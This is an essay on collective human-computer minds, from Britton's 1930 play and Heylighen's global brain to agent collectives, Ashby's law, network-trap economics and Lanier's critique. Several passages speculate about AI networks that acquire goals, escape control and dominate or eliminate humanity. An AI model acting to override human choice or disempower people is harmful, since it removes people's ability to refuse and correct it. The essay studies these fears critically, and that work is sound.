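# Collective Human-Computer Minds: Individual Autonomy and the Risk of Domination or Extinction

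## What a collective mind is, and what people fear from it

A collective mind is a system of people, computers or both that takes in information and reaches decisions as a whole, whether or not it is conscious. Nineteenth-century sociologists had a similar idea when they compared societies with living bodies, and in the 1990s a small group of researchers came to expect the Internet to become one. Other proposed versions link human brains to each other, or consist of AI programs with no human members. Supporters hope such systems will solve problems no individual could. Critics think they would deprive people of their independence, and possibly their lives.

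The English writer Lionel Britton put the idea on stage in London in April 1930. In his play *Brain: A Play of the Whole Earth*, humanity builds a mechanical brain in the Sahara. The brain outgrows the desert and takes over the world's thinking. Thomas Moynihan recounts in *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?* that people slowly lose all autonomy until they act in unison, like neurons in one enormous nerve centre. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Britton, Lionel*, by the end of the play, millions of years later, humanity is too docile to respond to the approaching end of the world, and everyone dies when a wandering star hits the planet.

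The audience found this funny. A London correspondent reported yells from the stalls when the offstage voice of the Brain, after talking for ten minutes without a break, said it would soon stop because nobody would be left to listen. The Auckland *Sun* printed the account in June 1930 under the headline *Storm of Protest*. But Britton was serious, and he sided with the machine. He was a socialist with Stalinist sympathies, and in the final moments his Brain laments that humanity did not collectivise sooner. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who otherwise admired him, objected that a brain rules its body as an autocrat, and asked whether we have any reason to suppose that hair and nails like being cut. One could put the same question to every later author who compares society with a brain, since the comparison doesn't settle who would rule whom.

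In Britton's story, the star kills everyone, but the machine had left people unable to do anything about it. Losing one's autonomy and losing one's life are different misfortunes, and much of the writing on collective minds fails to distinguish them.

### Three forms of collective mind

The oldest proposal is to connect people through computers. It is usually called the global brain, meaning the collective mind that all people would form together with their computers and the links between them. The standard short account is Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, written in 2000 by Francis Heylighen, a cybernetician in Brussels. By his definition, no person, organisation or computer controls the system, because its "thought" is spread over all its components. Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen also proposed applying a rule about the brain to web pages. Under this rule, named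 after the psychologist Donald Hebb, two neurons that fire in close succession strengthen their connection. Similarly, if one user opens two pages within a short interval, the link between them grows stronger, or a new link appears. Links that few people follow fade and may vanish. The structure develops from users' habits without anyone planning it, and later users find their way by it.

A second proposal is to join brains directly, so that people exchange thoughts without speaking or writing. The link might run through an exocortex, a hypothetical artificial extension of the brain's cortex to which several people could connect. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked what happens once people can copy and merge pieces of a self, and once a self can grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. Authors often call the result a hivemind,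 in either of two senses. In the broad sense, a hivemind is any set of individuals who together form a further agent, even if they also remain separate people. In the narrow sense, the individuals have merged into that agent so completely that nobody could recover them.

The remaining form needs no people. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task on its own, and an agent collective is a large number of such programs that share information and divide work towards a common end. The press often calls this a "swarm". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from about 1996, that large numbers of programs alone do not make a mind. He compared a random population of clever programs to pieces of brain tissue wired together at random, which nobody would expect to form a working cortex. He held that a mind appears only when the programs form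 an overall pattern, with a memory and a train of thought that no programmer put into any one of them. Philosophers have a related notion for human organisations, the group agent, which is a group whose organisation gives it beliefs and aims that an observer could not work out by looking at its members one by one.

These forms can turn into each other. People who work through AI agents all day already belong to a system of people and computers. A brain implant with Internet access would connect its owner to other people and to computers.

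### What it would mean to lose autonomy

Individual autonomy is a person's ability to form their own aims and judgements and act on them, including the ability to refuse. A collective mind could reduce autonomy by degrees, and smaller and larger losses need different remedies.

The mildest form of influence is advice. Principia Cybernetica Web insists that an intelligent web could only offer advice, "which you can take or leave", and that people will mostly be glad to take it because it will rest on far more experience than any one person has. People could still refuse this advice, but autonomy also includes forming one's own aims. Goertzel observed that a Web mind could strongly influence behaviour merely by shaping the computer environments in which people spend their time. Someone might therefore reject every recommendation and still want what the system had led them to want.

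Principia Cybernetica Web expects people who join a global brain to gain such an advantage that everyone else will have to imitate them or be left behind. It compares those who still refuse to hermits, and to people who won't use a car or a telephone. In a later paper, *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen generalized this into a rule that whenever a more productive variant appears, its competitors must follow suit or be eliminated. He applied the rule to individuals, groups, institutions and technologies, which makes "eliminated" ambiguous. Employees survive when their firm is eliminated, but eliminating a person could mean their death.

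A system controls people when their refusal no longer has any effect. Britton's human neurons are an extreme case, but there are everyday ones. Principia Cybernetica Web uses "global brain" in a narrow sense, for an intelligent web, and in a wide sense, for all of humanity interacting through that web. The global brain in the wide sense could adopt binding rules, for example on carbon dioxide, which people would have to obey as they obey national laws. States already exercise this kind of control, but control by a system whose reasons people could not examine and whose decisions they could not reverse would be new.

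Finally, elimination leaves no person who could refuse. This can happen without killing, because a person who dissolves into a hivemind in the narrow sense no longer exists, even if the body is healthy and the memories survive somewhere in the whole. Vinge thought that physical extinction might not be the scariest outcome. He imagined minds of human ability working as components inside larger ones, some with a single-minded devotion to their task that would have put a person of his day in a mental hospital.

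### The three fears

People who object to collective minds usually have one of three things in mind, and they seldom say which.

One fear is that the collective will override individual choice. Paulo Garrido, a contributor to a mailing list on the subject, wrote that if human society ever became an organism with a brain of its own, people should most probably kill it. He argued that society is a tool for enlarging the power and freedom of individuals, while an organism can only exist by limiting the freedom of its components, which in this case would be us. Heylighen replied that well-chosen common rules make people freer, in effect denying that Garrido's premise about organisms holds for a society. Whether it does depends on how such a system would actually work, not on whether it is called an organism.

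Another fear is that people outside the collective will be unable to understand its decisions. Authors most often have in mind unaugmented people, whose thinking is not extended by implants, brain links or constant machine assistance. With a global brain, even members would have this difficulty. Principia Cybernetica Web concedes that a global brain's conclusions would "in practice be too complex for a single person to comprehend". It replies that the system could simplify its reasoning and report the main factors, and that nobody fully understands society today either. The second point is less comforting than it sounds, because people who do not understand their society can still look for somebody who understands the part that concerns them.

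The gravest fear is that a collective mind will dominate humanity or eliminate it. Vinge named human extinction as one possible result of any kind of superhuman intelligence. Domination could also happen without an attack. In a little-known French novel of 1912 by Gaston de Pawlowski, discussed by Moynihan, people build machines and trade networks for their own purposes, and these slowly combine into a kind of organism that people then exist to feed. Nobody notices the change. Humanity loses its sovereignty to the organism, which is not conscious and so cannot enjoy the result. Current authors would call this gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over society step by step as machines replace them in its institutions.

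The three forms do not raise these fears equally.

| Form of collective mind | Choice overridden | Outsiders unable to follow | Humanity dominated or eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People connected through computers | Yes, mostly through pressure to join and influence over what people want | Yes, and members may not follow either | Indirectly, if people come to depend on a system they no longer steer |
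| Brains joined directly | Most acutely, since members may cease to be separate persons | Yes, for everyone without a link | Possibly, if those with links rule or displace those without |
| Many AI agents working as one | From outside only, since no person is a member | Most acutely, since every human is an outsider | Most directly, since the collective could carry on without people |

### How the idea developed

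Comparisons between a society and a body go back to the ancient Greeks. The sociologist Herbert Spencer was the first to work one out in detail with the biology of his day, and in *The Social Organism* (1860) he listed four similarities and four differences. Societies and organisms both start small, become more complex as they grow, have parts that come to depend on each other, and outlive those parts. Unlike an organism, a society has no fixed outward shape, and its members are scattered, move about, and can all feel. The last difference mattered most to Spencer. He thought the parts of an animal should serve the whole because the whole has a consciousness capable of happiness or misery. A society has no such consciousness, and its members "do not and cannot lose individual consciousness", so he thought their lives should not be merged into the life of the whole.

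This is still one of the better arguments on the subject, but it depends on the factual claims that a society has no consciousness of its own and that its members cannot lose theirs. Spencer made these claims in 1860, when nobody had proposed a way to join brains. If joining brains could make either claim false, his reason for putting the citizen before the society would no longer apply.

In 1919 the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler began to use the word "superorganism" for an organism made of organisms, such as an ant colony. Moynihan notes that Wheeler thought the ants had given up a lot to live this way. Workers have lost their wings, their fertility and the organs that would let them live alone, and they have smaller brains than their solitary ancestors. Wheeler dreaded the thought that humanity might be drifting the same way.

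Others were more optimistic. The Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described a "noosphere", a layer of thought forming around the planet, and believed that all evolution converges on a final unity that no catastrophe could prevent. The novelist H. G. Wells proposed a more practical "world brain", a unified body of knowledge open to everyone. The two men are often mentioned together, but a reader can accept all of Wells's proposal without accepting any of Teilhard's theory, because a shared encyclopedia has no power to make decisions.

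The cybernetician Valentin Turchin turned these visions into a theory in a 1977 book with the idea of a metasystem transition, in which something that used to be a whole becomes a part. The usual example is the step from single cells to bodies. A free-living cell feeds, reacts to its surroundings and reproduces by itself. Once cells live together as a body, each does a narrower job, relies on the others for the rest, and can no longer survive or reproduce on its own. Control moves up from the cells to the body, which can do things no cell could, such as run or see. Turchin expected the same to happen to people, with more and more memory, perception and action taking place at the level of society.

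Supporters of the global brain emphasize what the body gained when cells combined, while critics emphasize what the cells lost, and both are accurate. The comparison is weakest on individual autonomy, which matters most here, because a cell had no judgement to surrender and could not have objected. As Moynihan says, nature cannot teach us how we ought to act, so even a long run of such transitions would not show that people ought to go along with the next one.

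The phrase "global brain" seems to date from 1983, when the British writer Peter Russell used it as the title of a book. Computers played a minor role in the book. Russell thought that human society was approaching a threshold of size and complexity beyond which a higher form of awareness would emerge, and that meditation would help bring this about. He later worried about what sort of mind this would be, and compared humanity to a cancer that destroys its host. The biologist Gregory Stock did not share these worries. His *Metaman* (1993) described humanity and its technology as a superorganism that already exists and is largely good.

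In the same year, Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce intelligence greater than human. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. He already saw a "group mind" in Usenet, a network of discussion boards where administrators helped each other, and believed that the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity without it. Among the routes that involve people rather than machines alone, he thought the Internet was advancing fastest and might produce superhuman intelligence before any other route did. He wrote that even this egalitarian version, in which all mankind would wake up along with the network, can look like a nightmare, because our ideas of good and evil assume separate minds with limited communication between them.

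Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gives reasons for expecting faster hardware and better interfaces, but says much less about why a network with more capacity should at some point become an entity with a view of its own. He uses the metaphor "wake up" in place of a fuller explanation.

Goertzel divided the future into two phases. In Phase One, a Web mind exists as an intelligence separate from human beings, who deal with it through computer terminals or virtual-reality headsets. In Phase Two, most people, if not all, are drawn into it, and it becomes a collective of humans and machines. People might join physically, through implants or by moving their minds into computers, or they might join through their actions, as more of their work and leisure passed through the network and became part of its memory. He thought this second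 process had already begun in some parts of the population. He expected physical fusion to prevail eventually, though he called that an optimistic speculation.

He considered Phase One achievable with 1990s technology, based on his own theory of mind, which he acknowledged nobody had demonstrated in any specific and definitive way. He also reported that everyone who had thought seriously about the matter had reached much the same conclusions. However, he was drawing on a mailing list that admitted only people who had published on emerging Web intelligence, so their agreement is weak evidence. Heylighen later extrapolated the acceleration of innovation to a transition around 2040, but he says his trends can be only partly quantified, so the date deserves little weight.

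Goertzel and Heylighen helped to found the same research group and both used the term "global brain", but only Goertzel was describing something that could turn against its users. His Web mind would be "largely autonomous". Heylighen's global brain, as Principia Cybernetica Web describes it, is not an autonomous entity. It resembles a market. Its goals are whatever people collectively want, and it would cease to exist if they stopped using it.

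Later authors have developed these hints into four views. Heylighen thinks a global brain would leave people freer than they are now. A second group predicts that people will lose control without anyone taking it from them, because staying out would put them at too great a disadvantage. Some philosophers hold that merging minds could be worth the loss of individuality, and the darkest view is that a collective would outcompete or eliminate the people outside it. Values account for part of the disagreement, but much of it depends on four questions of fact. The first is whether brains can be joined closely enough for minds to merge, since the case for merging has little practical point if they can't. The second is whether a network can have aims of its own, like Vinge's waking entity, or is better modelled as a market. The third is whether connection weakens independent judgement, because Heylighen's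 optimism requires people to go on thinking for themselves once they are connected. The fourth is whether outsiders could follow the collective's decisions, which would give them at least a chance to contest them.

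## The view that a global brain would make people freer

Readers who associate words like "collective" and "control" with Stalin find it hard to believe that a global brain would make people freer. Heylighen has been responding to them since 2000.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The superorganism* argues that totalitarian rule, which was common in antiquity, comes from a person or clique protecting its privileges. Global integration works against such rulers. As firms, states and institutions come to depend on each other, each finds it harder to dominate the rest, so the new constraints fall mainly on dictators and robber barons. The paper suggests that this may explain why the United States, as the most powerful country, distrusts the United Nations. Ordinary people gain, because a more differentiated society offers them more kinds of education and work.

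But mutual dependence only protects people if it is roughly equal. A shop that sells through one large platform needs the platform far more than the platform needs it. In PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019), the philosopher of education Michael Peters makes a similar complaint about the network's hardware. He reports that undersea cables carry 99 per cent of Internet traffic, and that the number of cables partly owned by Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had risen eightfold in five years. His conclusion that whoever owns the cables will govern the Internet is too strong, since a cable's owner can overcharge competitors without deciding what anyone reads. Still, the figures show power concentrating on a network that Heylighen expected to disperse it. In *The Global Superorganism*, a paper from about 2000, Heylighen had allowed that some sectors might end in global monopolies,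 but he expected outsourcing and new specialist firms to make up for the lost diversity.

### Markets, traffic and advice

Heylighen thinks Soviet planning failed because it lacked feedback, a view he takes from Turchin, a cybernetician and Soviet dissident. A control system has a goal, measures how far the world is from it, acts, and then measures the effect, as a warm-blooded animal does when it shivers until its temperature returns to normal. Soviet planners sent commands down and largely ignored the results, so they could not even work out how many shoes the population needed. A market has this feedback. When people want more shoes than the shops have, the price rises, manufacturers make more, and the price falls again, even though nobody sets the total. The political scientist David Ronfeldt, in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, disagrees with the superorganism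 model but welcomes the clarification that healthy organisms have feedback and decentralised parts, which suit a democracy better than a dictatorship.

A global brain would respond to its users, including their unusual tastes, as a market responds to demand, so one person would get more early jazz and another more baroque music. But the comparison implies less control for people than it seems to, because the rich have more say than the poor over what a market produces. Heylighen also concedes in Principia Cybernetica Web's FAQ that markets produce booms, busts, inequality and pollution, and that a global brain would occasionally need correction, probably from an international body representing all users. His model for this body is the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes technical standards but cannot compel anyone to follow them.

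More damagingly, Heylighen concedes in his longer paper, when explaining why societies still need governments, that people can replace a government that works badly, for instance by voting it out, but cannot replace the global market. Nor could they replace a global brain that had no centre. Having no controller protects people from a tyrant, but it also leaves those who dislike what the system does to them with nobody to vote out. Heylighen's fallback is that everyone could stop using the network, which assumes that they could manage without it.

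Heylighen defends common rules with an analogy from driving. Cars give people a freedom of movement that earlier generations could hardly imagine, provided that everyone keeps to the same side of the road, whichever side that is. Drivers give up the freedom to use the other side, and in return they can go almost anywhere in reasonable safety. He expects the standards of a global brain to work the same way, as the technical standards of the Internet already do. Since they would apply to everyone, governments and corporations would find it harder to impose their own rules.

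The analogy suits conventions like this, where nobody much minds which rule applies as long as there is one. It suits limits on carbon dioxide, another of his examples, less well, because a coal miner and the resident of a low-lying island want different rules. Traffic rules also let drivers choose where to go, whereas critics of the global brain doubt that it would leave people that choice.

Heylighen mostly uses "freedom" to mean the range of things a person can do. He writes that life without technology and social support is a struggle for food and shelter, so people who drop out of society do not become freer. By that measure, he is probably right that a global brain would make most people freer. But having more options does not necessarily give people the ability to refuse. For example, someone may have ten thousand films to choose from and no way to watch any of them without the supplier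 keeping a record.

Heylighen's other safeguard is that an intelligent web would only give advice. But he also wanted the part of the network that chooses an action to connect directly to the part that carries it out. A shopping program would compare offers and then place the order itself. With a good enough brain interface, a person might only have to think "It's time to go home" for their software to pick a taxi, arrange the payment and have it come. The passenger could presumably still send it away. But advice protects people because nothing happens until they agree, and here the taxi comes unless they object.

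### The law of requisite variety

Critics often compare the global brain with the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who think and act as one. Heylighen replies that a Borg-like organisation would be "most inefficient". He derives this from the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. If the law implies what he says, his case has a firmer basis than an analogy.

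Ashby considered a regulator, which can be a person, an animal or a machine, that has to keep some outcome steady while the world disturbs it. By "variety" he meant the number of different states that something can take. Suppose that whenever the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, two different outcomes follow. Then this inequality holds:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

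If a regulator faces 64 kinds of disturbance and has only 8 possible responses, it must use at least one response for 8 or more disturbances, because 7 disturbances per response would cover only 56. Those disturbances then lead to at least 8 different outcomes, even if only one is acceptable. To guarantee a single outcome, the regulator would need at least 64 responses.

Suppose three people regulate together, each with the same 8 responses. If they must all act alike, the group has only 8 joint responses, and at least 8 outcomes remain. If each chooses separately, the group has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 joint responses, which is more than enough for 64 disturbances. The law then no longer rules out perfect control, but it does not guarantee it, because many of the 512 combinations may be useless, such as those in which three people carrying a table walk in different directions.

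Heylighen sees the same principle in ants. If ants only followed existing trails, the colony would starve once the food at the end of those trails ran out, so some ants have to make their own. He also cites N. Johnson's simulation of collective problem solving, in which more diverse individual approaches produced better collective solutions. He concludes that a global organism should maximise the diversity of its members' strategies and their capacity to decide for themselves, and that it can only do this by encouraging individuals to develop freely.

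### Variety without freedom

That conclusion does not follow from Ashby's law, which concerns the number of available responses, regardless of who selects them. During a flood, a commander can order one person to dig, another to pump and a third to carry sandbags. The commander can use every combination of these tasks without letting any of the three people choose. The cells of a body also do very different things without choosing to. An ant may leave the trail at random, but a machine could do that equally well. Machines could supply as much variety as a collective needs. Heylighen's global brain includes computers as well as people, and Ashby's law gives no reason to prefer people as the source of variety.

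Heylighen supplies most of a good reply to this. The law also applies to the commander, so a centre that made every decision for its members would need at least as much variety as all of them combined. Ten people with eight possible responses each already have more than a billion joint responses. No centre can handle that, so it has to delegate. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related point in the 1940s. Much useful knowledge is local and soon out of date, so it never reaches a central planner. A farmer knows which corner of a field floods, and people usually know better than a planner what they want for dinner. When a centre assigns the choices, this knowledge goes unused, and the responses will be worse even if they are just as varied.

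The reply shows that a collective would do badly if it decided everything from the centre, but it protects only people's freedom to choose how they carry out a task. Heylighen gives the example of a hospital that hires a cleaning firm. The hospital specifies which rooms must be clean and to what standard, and the firm decides how to clean them. He calls this functional autonomy. He adds that while organisations gain autonomy in how they perform their functions, they come to depend more on society to determine which functions are in demand. Functional autonomy therefore does not help a cleaner who would rather be a painter.

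The reply also fails to protect people who decide badly. Heylighen also relies on Aulin's law of requisite hierarchy, which holds that the better a system's parts can manage their own affairs, the fewer levels of command it needs. He accepts the converse, that incapable parts need more supervision. He says a higher-order system must step in when its subsystems are "incapable of making the right decisions". This exception looked harmless in 2000, when people were better than machines at most decisions. If machines became better at most of them, the same argument would support overruling people.

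The network also weakens the argument from local knowledge by collecting that knowledge. A farmer's advantage over a planner disappears once sensors in the field give the planner the same information. Heylighen's software agents learn what users like by observing which pages they use, and he imagined neural interfaces that would sense users' thoughts directly.

Even if a Borg-like collective were inefficient, that alone would not force it to change. The Soviet Union had a richer rival, and Heylighen uses the Cold War to show how a less successful bloc comes under pressure to open up. But he also thinks the global brain is very unlikely to split into rivals. A worldwide collective that suppressed its members would then have no competitor, and it could remain inefficient until some disturbance destroyed it.

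### The forecasts of 2000 against the record

Heylighen based this view on existing trends as well as theory. In Principia Cybernetica Web he called the development of the superorganism "mostly an extrapolation of existing trends", and said they showed increasing freedom, individualism, democracy and decentralisation. He had good grounds for this in 2000, because dictatorships had fallen in southern Europe, Latin America and the Soviet bloc over the previous quarter of a century.

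The trend has since reversed. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties in each country, recorded a worldwide decline in every year from 2006 to 2024. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which measures democracy, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in its 2025 report, the first autocratic majority in about twenty years. Meanwhile, the share of humanity online rose from less than a tenth to more than two-thirds. Governments such as China's have learned to filter the internet and watch their citizens through it, whereas Heylighen had also expected the free flow of information to make it harder for authoritarian regimes to plan repression or war.

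This doesn't prove that the Internet made people less free, since democracies can decline for many other reasons. But Heylighen based his prediction of greater freedom on a rising trend, and that trend reversed while Internet connections multiplied, so his theory would need other evidence.

Heylighen was more careful about privacy. A web that learns from its users needs only data on how often people go from one page to another, not on who they are. So Principia Cybernetica Web proposed a common standard for making the data anonymous, while each user's profile of tastes would stay "strictly on the user's own computer". Heylighen admitted that no such standard existed and that many firms were already collecting information about their customers. He also considered a huge central database of browsing behaviour, but thought it would probably be only a short-term solution.

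A quarter of a century later, the large platforms still keep profiles of their users on their own servers, and advertisers pay them to reach people who fit a given profile. Central storage has also spread beyond browsing data. PESA Agora quotes an estimate from 2019 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held close to 65 per cent of the cloud storage market. Heylighen was right that a program could recommend things without storing profiles centrally. But firms had a commercial reason to keep the data, and his picture of a network controlled by all its users took little account of its owners' interests.

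It is harder to say whether recommendation has increased diversity, as he predicted. He argued that web learning can only widen a reader's options, because it adds new links and leaves the author's own links in place. He also expected each site to adapt to its own visitors instead of the general public. Even the most eccentric minorities could then find kindred spirits, and his examples were Trotskyites, researchers in quantum gravity and followers of the Heaven's Gate cult. Much of this came true, and people with rare illnesses or obscure hobbies now find each other easily.

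Two of Heylighen's other claims count against the prediction, however. He holds that a brain can attend to no more than a few dozen messages a day. If so, whoever follows an extra link leaves something else unread. In *The Global Superorganism* he describes a "homogenizing effect" of global communication. People who must choose between similar options tend to take the one they meet most often, which makes it more common still, until it drives out the alternatives. He offers this as a reason why humanity will not split into separate blocs, but it would also reduce the diversity that he says makes a global brain intelligent.

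His examples also conflate diversity across the web with the diversity of opinions each person hears. If every sect can find its members, the web as a whole contains more sects, but each member may hear fewer opinions than before. The 39 followers of Heaven's Gate who killed themselves together in 1997 did not lack like-minded company. Experiments can test how strongly contact with like-minded people affects judgement.

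Heylighen wrote that the failure of one of his predictions should make people think harder, but that the failure of several would be "sufficient ground to abandon the model". He expected most of the developments to take place within 10 to 20 years, and many of the technical ones did. He foresaw constant wireless access, computers that recognise speech, and programs that recommend music by comparing people's tastes. He was wrong about automated tunnels carrying goods to people's basements, and he credited computer networks with the "surprisingly stable growth" of the new economy at about the time the dot-com bubble burst. His more serious failures were in predicting who would hold power over the network and its data, and his case for freedom depends on those predictions. A defender could call these failures temporary, since he gave the superorganism until about the middle of the century to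 become recognisable. By his own test, though, they cast serious doubt on the political half of the model.

### Heylighen's later account of the dangers

His hopes later grew, and so did his list of dangers. Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden?*, predicted that within a few decades the global brain would have practical versions of four divine attributes. It would know everything needed to solve people's problems, be available anywhere at any time, provide any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. This last aim differs from freedom, because a system that pursues it could have reason to override some of its users' goals, whereas the system he described in 2000 pursued whatever its users wanted.

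He named four main dangers on the way. Failures might cascade through a closely connected world, a risk he had earlier explained with a row of billiard balls. With less friction, a single shot sets more balls in motion, and a poor harvest in one country can similarly lead to job losses in another. "Psychological parasites" might make people lose touch with reality. People might lose some of their abilities through a passive and unnatural way of life. Changes that came too fast might provoke a conservative backlash.

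Of these, the loss of abilities is the most awkward for his own theory. He says that the global brain draws its intelligence from people with different experiences and points of view, and people who stopped exercising their judgement would have less of both to offer. He expects the global brain to challenge people as well as support them, so that they develop their abilities fully. But people who use a service because it saves them effort may stop using it if it becomes demanding.

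Heylighen's precautions include a "global immune system". In *The Global Superorganism* he had described a society's immune system as the mechanism that recognises and expels "trespassers" who do not obey the rules, with the police, the courts and the army as its basic components. This sounds sensible for computer viruses, but for psychological parasites somebody would have to decide which beliefs are parasites, and a government that wanted to suppress dissent could label it as one. Heylighen also counts the conservative backlash among the disturbances, although the people taking part in it might just be refusing changes they do not want.

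Heylighen has remained an optimist. In a later summary, he acknowledged "a large number of dangers on the road" but called his scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and a counterweight to predictions of doom. In *Glossary of concepts related to Evolutionary Worldviews, Noosphere and Human Energy*, Heylighen, De Bruycker and colleagues present their work as an answer to a climate of "meaninglessness, anxiety and despair". In March 2026, Heylighen published an essay on cultivating the noosphere in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*. Its subtitle says that people's role in the age of AI is to grow information rather than consume it.

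The philosopher Susan Schneider (2026) also expects a global brain, but does not think it would serve its users in this way. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, she argues that increasingly capable AI systems will connect people, cloud platforms and everyday devices into networks that "evolve goals", and she asks how anyone could control them. If such networks did acquire goals of their own, Heylighen could no longer assume that demand would steer them.

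## The view that people lose control because they cannot afford to stay out

Schneider worries about networks that develop goals of their own, but other critics think people could lose control even if the network has no goals and no tyrant seizes control. On their account, each person joins because life outside gets harder as others join. Once nearly everyone has joined, institutions that used to need people's work and consent can gradually do without both.

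Heylighen himself made the first half of this argument when he predicted that outsiders would have to imitate the members or be left behind. He also assured readers that the network would end if people stopped using it, but his prediction makes that much less reassuring, because nobody will want to leave first if whoever leaves falls behind.

Principia Cybernetica Web assumes that people will join a global brain because membership is good for them, and that the global brain could tolerate the few who refuse as long as they did no harm. But people can also join because staying out has become worse, and in that case their joining is little evidence that they gained.

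### The price of staying out

A small model with invented numbers shows the difference. Let n be the share of the population that has joined a network, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody), and let points measure how well off a person is:

staying out pays 10 − 8n

joining pays 4 + 3n

When nobody has joined, everyone has 10 points, and joining the empty network would give a person only 4. As membership grows, members find more people to deal with, while outsiders lose the shops, employers and friends that have moved onto the network. If n is the share of people who have joined, an outsider has 10 − 8n points and a member has 4 + 3n. These are equal when n = 6/11, or about 55 per cent. People do better outside until membership passes that share. After that they do better inside, so everyone still outside joins, and everyone ends up with 7 points instead of the original 10.

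At 80 per cent membership, a person gets 3.6 points by staying out and 6.4 by joining, so each person who joins is acting sensibly, even though each new member makes things slightly worse for those who remain outside. Getting back is much harder. One person who leaves the full network falls from 7 points to 2, and leaving is the better choice only if more than 45 per cent of the population leaves at the same time. In practice, "if people stopped using it" would require a departure on that scale.

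If people were all alike, the process would never start, because the first person to join would lose 6 points. But people differ, so suppose the population consists of five groups of equal size, which get an extra 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0 points from being members.

| Share already inside | Staying out pays | Joining pays, without the extra | Who joins next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 4 | The group with 7 extra |
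| 20% | 8.4 | 4.6 | The group with 4 extra |
| 40% | 6.8 | 5.2 | The group with 2 extra |
| 60% | 5.2 | 5.8 | The groups with 1 and 0 extra |
| 100% | 2 | 7 | Nobody is left |

The groups finish with 14, 11, 9, 8 and 7 points. The two most enthusiastic groups are better off than before, the other three are worse off, and the average has fallen from 10 to 9.8. The enthusiasts joined because they liked the network, and they unintentionally pressured the others into joining.

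This outcome depends on the numbers. If joining gave 4 + 8n points, people would feel the same pressure to join but would end up with 12 points each, more than the 10 they had before anyone joined. Most people probably ended up better off in this way with the telephone. If outsiders lost nothing when others joined, staying out would always give 10 points, and only the enthusiasts would join. A trap therefore requires that joining harm those who stay out. Seeing everyone join isn't enough to identify a trap, so an observer has to find out what people would choose if they could all leave together.

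### Students who would pay to be rid of TikTok

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) defines a trap by two conditions. A person is better off using a product than going without it while others use it, but would be better off still if nobody used it. In the model above, a member of the full network is 5 points better off than they would be outside it (7 − 2), but 3 points worse off than if nobody had joined (10 − 7). Economists usually measure only the first difference, so they would count that network as a success.

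The experiment took place online in 2023 with American college students. The final samples were 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users, and 272 users of map apps. The economists asked users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A computer would then draw an amount, and a selected student would be paid that amount to deactivate if it was higher than the student's price. This gives people a reason to be honest, because naming an inflated price can only lose them a deal they would have liked.

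On average, users wanted $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. When the economists told them that all other participating students at their university would get a similar offer, the prices fell to $39 and $37. The economists then asked about having all participants at the university, including the student answering, deactivate together. TikTok users would pay an average of $24 for this, and Instagram users $6. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users preferred four weeks without the platform to four weeks with it, provided that the others left too.

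The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2025, and the economists followed it with a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). The brief includes non-users, which raises the average payment to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Among TikTok non-users, 83 per cent would pay something to have the others stop, which is direct evidence that the platform harms outsiders, as a trap requires. The Instagram figure is much less reliable because it includes only 25 non-users. Users who wished a platform did not exist most often said they still used it for fear of missing out. Map apps produced no trap, and only 5 per cent of respondents said they would prefer a world without them, so the students were not simply hostile to phones or large technology firms.

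The study has several weaknesses. The economists would carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but their recruiting company's panel covered about 7 per cent of undergraduates at the colleges involved. The students didn't know how unlikely this made the deactivation, and those in the Instagram experiment put the chance at around 45 per cent. Those who thought it more likely also valued the platform's existence less, so doubts about the offer probably made the trap look smaller than it was. Selection would have made it look larger. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and among the Instagram users, 57 per cent of those who agreed would have preferred a world without the app, compared with 39 per cent of those who declined.

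Although 60 per cent of the TikTok users would have paid for a month's shared break from the app, only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps many of them wanted a rest from TikTok but would have been sorry to lose it for good.

Even so, the experiment makes the first step of the argument credible, because large numbers of people used something they would have paid to remove. But it provides little evidence about losing control, because a student who quits Instagram can still rent a room and see a doctor, and the average TikTok user would leave for $55. People would demand far more to leave a network through which they earned their living, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on one.

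The study also qualifies the claim that no tyrant is needed. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies gain by making life worse for people who don't buy their product. The iPhone, for example, shows messages from other phones in green bubbles, and some teenagers dread being the one whose messages are green. In the model, a company can raise the 8 in 10 − 8n, and a regulator could lower it. The policy brief recommends restricting the design features that make people afraid of being left out.

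### Lanier and the all-wise collective

People can join a network without giving up their judgement to it, but the computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought they were giving it up anyway. In *Digital Maoism*, Lanier (2006) complained that Wikipedia kept describing him as a film director because he had made one experimental short, which he hoped nobody would ever see again. Whenever someone corrected the entry, the error returned within a day, and reporters began to ask him about his film career. He was bothered less by the mistake than by the authority people gave to a text with no visible author. He thought they were coming to treat the Internet as an oracle and lowering their own standards to make it seem intelligent.

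Lanier also noticed a reason for joining besides the fear of falling behind. In a large organisation, people who are afraid of saying the wrong thing are safer if the group says it. As a consultant, he used to propose ideas and test them, but clients had started asking him to fill in surveys and edit collective essays instead, so he was doing much less for the same fee. Because this deference suits nearly everyone involved, it may be harder to reverse than deference that people resent.

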